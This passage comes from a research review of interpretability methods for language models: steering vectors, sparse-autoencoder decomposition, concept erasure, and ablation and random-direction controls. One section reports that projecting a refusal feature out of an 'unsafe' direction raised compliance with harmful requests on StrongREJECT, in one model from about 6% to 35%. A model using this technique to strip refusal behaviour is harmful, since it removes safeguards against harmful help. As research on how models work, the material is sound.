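The covariance filter automatically selects what to remove. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* instead splits a mean difference into inspectable parts. The researchers pair positive with negative activations and train a sparse autoencoder on the difference within each pair. An autoencoder is a network trained to convert its input into a set of numbers, called features, and reconstruct the input from them. A sparse autoencoder is limited to a few features for each input.

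Here, the encoder converts a difference $x$ into 16 features, with about four of them above zero on average and the rest at zero. The decoder multiplies each feature by a learned vector and adds the results:

$$f = \sigma(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b)), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f$$

ReLU turns negative values into zero, and $\sigma$ keeps only the largest of the rest. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a vector in the residual stream's space, so it can serve as a direction. To name a feature, the researchers steer with its vector and have GPT-5.4 describe how the answers change. Other model judges then discard features that are irrelevant, inconsistent or duplicated.

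They applied this to two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, at half and three quarters of their depth. One extraction set contrasted biomedical questions with everyday instructions, and the other unsafe with safe answers. To measure consistency, they steered the models on 128 instructions, had a judge name the most prominent concept each steered answer introduced, and computed the average similarity between the names. In seven of the eight combinations of model, depth and extraction set, the mean difference scored 0.14 to 0.24, while the remaining features averaged 0.29 to 0.55. Part of this improvement comes from how the features were selected.

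The exception was the unsafe direction in Qwen at half depth, where the mean difference scored 0.50 and the features averaged 0.44. This direction mostly made the model write about cyberattacks, so it was consistent because it represented a topic, which is the kind of confound the decomposition should reveal.

Features can be lexical too. The researchers' labels include 'Frequent use of the word "patients"' and "Explosives-related language", and several other features of the unsafe direction are topics such as hacking or trafficking. A highly consistent feature can still be lexical, because a vector that makes the model write one particular word would be very consistent. The autoencoder also can't separate a word from a concept if the two always occur together in the differences, because a single feature would reconstruct both.

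The decomposition can still find components that a researcher would not have guessed. The unsafe directions included features for refusing a request or calling it illegal. The researchers projected one such feature out of each direction and measured compliance with harmful requests on StrongREJECT, a benchmark where higher scores mean more harmful help.

| Model and depth | Unsteered | Unsafe direction | Refusal feature removed |
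|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 50% | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.352 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 75% | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 50% | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.084 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 75% | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The original directions had little effect, apparently because they pushed the model towards harmful content and refusal at once. Removing the refusal feature had a large effect in one case and a small effect or none in the others, so the features don't always isolate a component that matters.

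The parts also depend on the method used to split the direction. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of vectors, consistency was similar but the features differed. For unsafe answers in Llama at 75% depth, the autoencoder produced features for disruption, emotional grooming, hacking and explosives, while singular value decomposition produced only one surviving feature, the use of the word "online". Which features a researcher removes as "lexical" therefore depends on the method, the number of features and the judge that named them.

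### Linear concept erasure

Linear concept erasure, an earlier method, changes the activations instead of the direction. The researcher labels each text by a nuisance variable, such as whether it contains "kill", and transforms all activations so that the two groups have the same mean. The simplest way is to project out the difference between the means. On those texts, a linear classifier such as logistic regression then can't predict whether a text contains "kill" any better than by giving every text the same probability.

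This guarantee covers only linear information. Suppose one coordinate is 3 or −3 equally often for texts with the word, and 0 for texts without it. Both groups have a mean of 0, so no linear classifier can use that coordinate to tell them apart, but squaring it separates them perfectly. The model's later layers are nonlinear, so they may still be able to use information about the word.

Erasing the word's direction can also remove the concept if the word and the concept are correlated. In the earlier example, the word occurs in 90% of the texts with the concept and 10% of the others. Texts with the word mostly have the concept too, so the difference between texts with and without the word is $w + 0.8c$ rather than $w$. Projecting this out of the concept's mean difference raises its cosine with $c$ from 0.385 to 0.97 but leaves only a third of the concept's component, so noise affects the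 result more. If the word and the concept always occurred together, nothing would remain. To avoid this, the researcher can estimate the word's vector from separate texts in which the word and the concept are unrelated.

### Balancing the texts first

Balancing a word across the two halves of an extraction set avoids the distortion that projection causes. In the example with a cosine of 0.5, balanced texts would give $c$ itself, apart from noise, whereas projection gives a vector 30 degrees away from $c$. Balancing also doesn't require an estimate of $w$.

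The main drawback of balancing the texts by word is noise. Suppose there are 1,000 texts with the concept and 1,000 without it, and the word occurs in 900 of the first group and 100 of the second. Keeping 100 texts of each combination leaves 200 per group, which makes the noise variance of the mean difference five times as large as with the full set. A better option is to compute the mean difference separately for texts with and without the word, then average the two. This uses all the texts, and the variance is only about 2.8 times as large as without balancing. Neither option works if every text with the concept contains the word. The researcher then has to write new texts, delete the word from the existing ones or fall back on projection.

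Researchers can also balance what the model is about to write, which was probably the source of the "Imagine" component. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) did this in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* for a direction that switches a model between two tasks. Each prompt states whether certain connections in a network are present and includes an instruction to report either the first fact or the second. Both versions of a prompt contain the same facts, chosen so that the correct answer is the same under either instruction, so the direction can't simply represent "True" or "False". The wording of the instruction still differs because it defines the task.

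In the planted-topic test, the unfiltered direction from naturally mixed topics scored slightly higher than the filtered direction from skewed topics (0.565 against 0.543), and filtering the naturally mixed set gave the highest score, about 0.62. These differences are uncertain because the test covered only ten concepts, but they suggest that filtering is more useful in addition to balancing than instead of it. A filter or an autoencoder may also reveal confounds that nobody thought to balance.

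Projecting the nuisance vector out of a direction makes the cosine between them zero by construction, so a cosine of zero is not evidence that the confound is gone.

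## Steering and ablation as tests of what a direction encodes

Cosines and AUROCs describe the activations, but they can't show whether the model's behaviour depends on a direction. To test that, researchers change the activations while the model runs. With $\hat v$ for the direction scaled to length one and $\alpha$ for the strength, the two standard interventions are

$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha\,\hat v, \qquad h_{\text{ablated}} = h - (\hat v \cdot h)\,\hat v$$

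Steering tests whether adding the direction is sufficient to change the behaviour, while ablation tests whether the component along the direction is necessary for it.

Steering and ablation can give different results for the same direction. Steering may push activations to values that never occur in ordinary use, so a change in behaviour doesn't establish that the unsteered model relies on the direction. Ablation may change nothing even if the model uses the concept, because the model also represents it along other directions or because later layers rebuild the missing component. Researchers often ablate at every layer and token position to prevent this rebuilding.

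### How a contaminated direction can pass

In the earlier worked example, the mean difference had a component of 1 along the concept and 2.4 along the word "kill". Steering along it at strength 2.6 adds one unit of the concept, the same amount as steering along the true concept vector at strength 1. A researcher who measures only harmfulness will see it rise and may conclude that she has found a harm direction, although most of what she added was the word.

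The contaminated direction can steer the concept and still pass or fail an ablation test depending on whether the test prompts contain "kill". If we ignore the baseline and noise, a text with the concept but not the word has the activation (1, 0). Ablating the direction leaves 85% of the concept's component, so behaviour may hardly change. A text with both the concept and the word has the activation (1, 3). Its word component is large, which makes the projection large, and subtracting that projection lowers the concept's component to −0.21.

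In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model answered "entailment" almost every time, so it was nearly perfect on rules where that is correct and always wrong on the others, such as the rule for whether "Alice is married to Bob" is compatible with "Alice is married to Alice".

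In one study, researchers built a direction from the difference between successful and failed cases. The correct answer to a contradiction item is "contradiction" and the wrong one is "entailment", so this difference can't separate better reasoning from a preference for one label. Steering only on the contradiction rules raised accuracy from 0% to 100%. Steering on the entailment rules lowered it from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" 298 times.

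The second test was informative because the model already handled those rules and could answer with the same two labels. Testing on unrelated trivia questions would probably not have revealed the problem, since "contradiction" is not a possible answer to them.

### A direction that predicts but barely steers

The opposite result, good detection but little control, is harder to interpret. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied the realization effect from behavioural economics. People tend to take more risks after a loss on paper, such as a drop in the price of a share they still hold, than after a loss they have realized by selling.

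Walsh and Barkett first gave 25 models vignettes about gains and losses and asked for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5. The models' answers depended on the framing, but not in the same way as people's do. For example, the models wagered more after larger realized losses, whereas people usually become more cautious.

They then computed a difference-in-means direction at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B from 756 matched pairs of realized and paper scenarios. The pairs covered finance, budgets, casinos and several other domains. The table gives the share of pairs in which the realized version had the higher projection.

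| Test prompts | Pairs | Correctly ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 756 | 89.2% |
| Held-out pairs of the same kind | 756 | 91.1% |
| Casino and finance prompts that ask for a wager | 324 | 80.6% |
| New prompts written by DeepSeek | 28 | 92.9% |
| New wager prompts written by DeepSeek | 12 | 75.0% |

The direction clearly generalises to new prompts, although the last two rows rest on few pairs. But its projection barely predicted how much the model wagered. Across all prompts, a projection one standard deviation higher went with a wager 84 francs larger, but after controlling for domain, amount and other features of the prompt, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer significant. Within matched pairs, changes in projection and wager had a correlation of 0.07.

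The steering test added the direction at the last token while Gemma answered 648 casino and finance prompts. Positive strengths push towards "realized" and negative strengths towards "paper". The comparison covers the 473 to 483 prompts that Gemma answered validly both with and without steering.

| Strength | Mean change in wager (francs) | Mean change in risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.80 | +0.094 |
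| +50 | +7.24 | +0.013 |
| +75 | +8.21 | −0.025 |
| +100 | +15.24 | −0.050 |
| +150 | +12.80 | −0.080 |

The median change was zero in every row. Wagers rose slightly whichever way the researchers steered, which suggests that steering disturbed the model generally rather than controlling its wagers. The mean risk rating fell steadily as steering strength increased, but the changes were tiny on a five-point scale, and without uncertainty intervals it is unclear whether they are more than noise.

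Walsh and Barkett argue that weak steering can't explain the null result, because even weak steering should have the opposite effect when its sign is flipped. That argument is not very convincing, because steering that is too weak, or at the wrong layer or token, might produce no detectable effect in either direction. They tested one layer and one token position in one model. At strength −50, about a third of the answers also failed to follow the required format of two integers.

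The null result also doesn't show what the direction encodes. The model may represent realization status without using it to choose a wager. Or the direction may encode wording, since the two halves of each pair need different words to say that an account is open or closed. Walsh and Barkett allow that it may track a broad contrast between open and closed. They also steered the model on a more direct task, labelling each scenario as realized or paper. The share labelled "realized" rose from 14.0% to 19.8% with positive steering and fell to 12.0% with negative steering. This is weak evidence of some effect on meaning, because overall accuracy stayed near 50% and some prompts accidentally contained the instruction twice.

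### When the measure can't detect the effect

A steering result can also be null because the measure is too crude. Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, examined this possibility for empathy in instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Jisun separates Resonance (responding with warmth and feeling) from Recognition (showing an understanding of what the other person is going through).

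For each direction, Jisun took 100 highly rated and 100 poorly rated replies from a labelled collection of online peer support and computed the difference in mean activations at the last token. Both directions separated new examples in all three models. The separation shrank but persisted after Jisun subtracted the part that a score from sentence embeddings could predict. Jisun applied this correction only to detection and steered with the original mean differences, so any lexical confound in those vectors remained.

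Jisun scored the steered replies with a classifier that rates each kind of empathy from 0 to 2. The table compares the gains from steering with the natural gap, which is the difference in scores between the model's unsteered replies to emotional prompts and to neutral ones.

| Model | Gain in affective score from Resonance | Natural gap | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.29 | 1.10 | 26% |
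| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 1.39 | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.05 | 1.29 | 4% |

Steering with Recognition left the cognitive score flat in every model. Before calling this a null result, Jisun checked whether the classifier could have detected a change. On this score, the classifier could not distinguish Qwen's replies to emotional prompts from those to neutral prompts. Jisun then wrote 16 pairs of equally warm replies, with only one reply in each pair showing a specific understanding of the person's situation. The classifier scored that reply higher in 11 pairs, which is not significantly better than chance. On a separate test set, it never predicted the middle of its three levels.

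Jisun therefore describes the effect of Recognition steering as unmeasurable rather than absent. The test of whether people perceive the Resonance effect was also inconclusive. Six volunteers showed no preference between steered and unsteered replies, but they had also failed to reliably identify the warmer reply in pairs written to differ in warmth (23 of 42 judgements).

The positive result for Resonance has a different problem. The classifier was trained on the same kind of labels that defined the direction, and it may score emotional language higher. A direction that only added phrases such as "I'm so sorry to hear that" could therefore raise the score. Jisun acknowledges that the study can't separate added empathy from added emotional register.

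### What a random direction can rule out

Pushing a model's activations far enough in any direction can change its output, so researchers often compare their direction with random directions of the same length. This comparison matters in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether Qwen3-14B represents deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning differently. (Abduction is inference to the best explanation.) The study used 250 problems of each kind, but each kind came from a different benchmark, and the abductive problems had two answer options while the others had four.

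A probe on layer 32 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. It identified the source benchmark equally well because the two labels coincide. Sahoo and colleagues used regression to remove everything in the activations that source, number of options and response length could predict linearly. Accuracy then fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance.

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the separation comes entirely from format. The drop in accuracy is weak evidence for this, because removing the source also removes the label, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented the three kinds of reasoning perfectly. They acknowledge that the regression may have removed genuine signal, and they leave a version without source identity to future work. Their separate test of option count is also hard to trust. They report 33.3% accuracy for a classifier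 given only the number of options, but it should reach about 67% by identifying every abductive problem and assigning one label to the rest. The original 100% accuracy is still no evidence of a reasoning representation, because the design can't distinguish reasoning from source.

The steering test used up to 15 problems that the model had answered incorrectly. After the difference between the average activations for two kinds of reasoning was added to the model's activations, it solved 40.0% of them. This is weak evidence of an effect on reasoning, because the model also solved 31.7% on average with 20 random directions of the same length, and five of those did at least as well as the real one (p = 0.286). However, the gap amounts to only about one problem, so the test could easily have missed a modest real effect.

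Steering with a random direction can change the behavior being measured. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steers the events in stories written by an OLMo model, and one random direction reduced social events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two of the strengths tested. A single random direction may therefore be an unrepresentative control.

The length of a direction also affects how much steering changes the text. In Jisun's first comparison, random directions seemed to change the text far less than the empathy directions did, but they were also shorter. At equal length, they changed the replies about as much as the Recognition direction did. The Resonance direction still raised the affective score in Qwen and Llama more than any of the 12 random directions of equal length.

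### Why it is a weak control for vocabulary

A random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions has a typical cosine of about 0.016 with any given vector. Steering along it at strength 2.6 therefore moves the activation by only about 0.04 along both the concept direction and the word direction. This tests whether a push of strength 2.6 affects the output, but not the effect of the concept or the word.

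Suppose one unit along the concept raises a harmfulness score by 10 points, and one unit along "kill" raises it by 5 because the scorer reacts to the word. Steering with the contaminated direction at strength 2.6 then moves activations 1 unit along the concept and 2.4 units along "kill", which adds 10 + 12 = 22 points, while a random direction adds less than 1. A researcher who compares only these two results would attribute all 22 points to the "harm direction", although 12 of them come from the word.

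Directions with known confounds have outperformed random vectors of equal length. Xu found that random vectors left the overall quality score at about 3.22, while the analogy direction with the "Imagine" component raised it to 3.94. Gao and colleagues' directions clearly outperformed five random vectors in the original answer format and two others, but their average advantage was about zero when the researchers reversed the answers.

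Researchers also shuffle the labels, reversing each pair in the extraction set with probability one half before averaging. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, did this for seven behaviours in four instruction-tuned models. Across 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength, the real directions raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average. The average effect was close to zero for shuffled directions, for random directions of equal length, and for random directions scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real ones did.

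Shuffling is no better as a lexical control, because reversing a pair reverses the difference in vocabulary along with the difference in concept. The shuffled direction can also still resemble the original or its reverse after rescaling. With 100 pairs, for example, 55 might point one way and 45 the other, which leaves a tenth of the shared difference, while averaging also reduces the variation between pairs to about a tenth.

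*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) reports this in Qwen3-14B. About a quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the target direction, and shuffled directions more closely aligned with the target tended to have larger effects. An average near zero, like Raj's, can hide such cases because some shuffled directions point towards the target and others point away from it.

A stronger control is a direction for the suspected confound itself. For the word "kill", a researcher could take activations on harmless prompts that contain it, such as questions about killing a Python process, and subtract activations on harmless prompts that don't. For the topic of violence, the researcher could contrast harmless texts labelled as about violence with harmless texts about baking, much as Xenos and colleagues used topic labels in their planted-topic test. In the example above, steering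 with the word direction at strength 2.6 would raise the harmfulness score by 13 points, so vocabulary could explain over half of the 22-point gain.

Jisun's study contains a partial control of this kind. The Recognition and Resonance directions both came from labelled replies in the same peer-support collection, so they share many features of that source. Adding Recognition didn't reliably raise the affective score in any model. Generic features of supportive replies therefore probably don't explain the gain from Resonance, but warm vocabulary could still explain it, because Resonance contains more of it than Recognition does. Steering with a direction built from emotional words in unempathetic text would test this.

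### Swapping a component between paired prompts

Steering and ablation change activations by amounts the researcher chooses. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, used naturally occurring activation values instead. They gave models a false claim and varied only how authoritative it sounded. One prompt contains the sentence "The grass is definitely purple", and the other presents the same claim as an unverified rumour. Both end with a question about the colour of the grass. The model can follow the context and answer "purple" or follow its memory and answer "green".

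The authority direction came from a different set of prompts, in which the claim was true, so context and memory agreed. It is the mean activation for high-authority prompts minus the mean for low-authority ones. Shih and colleagues then took a pair of prompts with a false claim and gave the low-authority prompt its partner's component along that direction:

$$h'_{L} = h_{L} + (\hat v \cdot h_{H} - \hat v \cdot h_{L})\,\hat v$$

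They also made the reverse swap and repeated both at eight layers. If $p_H$ and $p_L$ are the shares of high- and low-authority prompts on which the model follows the context, and $p'_H$ and $p'_L$ are the shares after the swaps, their measure is

$$\text{gap closure} = \frac{(p'_L - p_L) + (p_H - p'_H)}{p_H - p_L}$$

On the colour questions, gap closure was 68% in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B, and random swaps had almost no effect. Gap closure adds the effects of two swaps, so a complete exchange of behaviour would be 200%. For example, if the shares start at 90% and 10% and the swaps move them to 63% and 37%, gap closure is 68%, although each swap covers only about a third of the gap.

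The controls included directions that were built from real activations and lay at right angles to the authority direction. These resemble the model's natural variation more closely than random vectors do. The authority direction had at least twice the effect of the strongest such control in all three models. Its advantage over another set of controls, which matched how the activations vary along different directions, was clear in Qwen but small in Llama and marginal in OLMo.

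To test whether the direction was specific to colours, they repeated the experiment in Qwen with questions about what objects are made of. The table gives the gap closure for each combination.

| Direction learned on | Colour questions | Material questions |
|---|---|---|
| The same task | 74% | 57% |
| The other task | 21% | 9% |

In each case, the swapped values came from the task being tested, so only the direction differed. Most of the effect was therefore specific to the task used to learn the direction. On the material questions, the strongest control closed 4% of the gap, not far below the 9% for the colour direction.

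In a further experiment, Shih and colleagues kept the material direction but took the values from colour prompts. This closed 68% of the gap, compared with 8% when the values no longer matched their authority level. Average values for high and low authority worked about as well as individual ones. The two tasks may therefore share a signal for high or low authority but represent it along different directions.

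The evidence against a purely lexical reading is fairly good. Directions learned from other cues, such as the credibility of the source, cited evidence or agreement among people, also made the model follow the context when it saw a different kind of cue. We would not expect a direction for the word "definitely" to do that.

In another test, adding a second direction at each layer more than doubled the effect of the swap on new colour questions. But pairs of directions built with shuffled authority labels did at least as well in all 99 attempts, so the improvement was not evidence that the second direction represented authority.

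Shih and colleagues also tested facts about states and countries. A direction learned on one set identified authority on the other with an AUROC of at least 0.995. However, swapping along it at any single layer changed the model's choice by at most 4 percentage points, while authority itself changed the choice by 45 to 49 points. The colour swaps covered eight layers, so the two results are not quite comparable.

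### Tying a change in behaviour to the concept

An intervention is better evidence that a direction encodes a concept when vocabulary alone can't raise the score. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), for example, instructs its GPT-4o judge not to reward a steered text merely for mentioning the target word once, but a judge may not follow such an instruction fully. A safer method is to list the words that the direction promotes, delete or replace them in both the steered and unsteered texts, and score what remains. For Resonance, this would test whether the steered replies still seem more empathetic without their stock expressions of sympathy.

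The test prompts should also come from topics absent from the extraction set and contain none of its characteristic words. Steering with a direction for violence as a topic would tend to introduce violence into the response to a neutral prompt about gardening, whereas steering with a direction for harmfulness should change how the model treats requests that could hurt someone. Raj built sycophancy directions from questions about either language research or politics and tested each on the other subject. The effect on the other subject had the intended sign in 14 of 16 cases and was clearly above zero in nine. In the nine cases with a clear effect on the original subject, a median of 46.5% of that effect carried over.

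Another test is to change the answer format. Raj chose the steering strengths on two-option questions, then asked for free responses and had a judge rate them from 0 to 4.

| Behaviour | Steered against it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only the sycophancy directions had the intended effect when steering both toward and away from the trait. Steering in either direction along the hallucination vector increased hallucination. This would be hard to explain if the vector simply represented hallucination, but general damage to the model might cause it.

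Side-effect checks can reveal such damage. Raj chose steering strengths that limited the loss of accuracy to 3 percentage points on three benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. Accuracy on mathematical word problems, which played no part in that choice, still fell by 10 points on average, though the test had only 64 questions and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases. The model's predictions of ordinary text also worsened, especially at higher strengths.

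Steering or ablation can change the length of replies, which can directly distort the score. When Jisun ablated the Recognition direction in Gemma, GPT-4o's rating of cognitive empathy fell by 0.40 on a seven-point scale, relative to random ablations. The replies also became shorter, from about 100 words to 66, and GPT-4o tended to rate longer replies higher. After adjustment for length and prompt, the drop was 0.13 and no longer significant. The classifier's score fell by 0.20, and by 0.19 after the same adjustment. Since the classifier scores only the first 64 tokens, shorter replies are unlikely to explain its result, though the ablation may have changed other features of the text, such as how specific the replies were.
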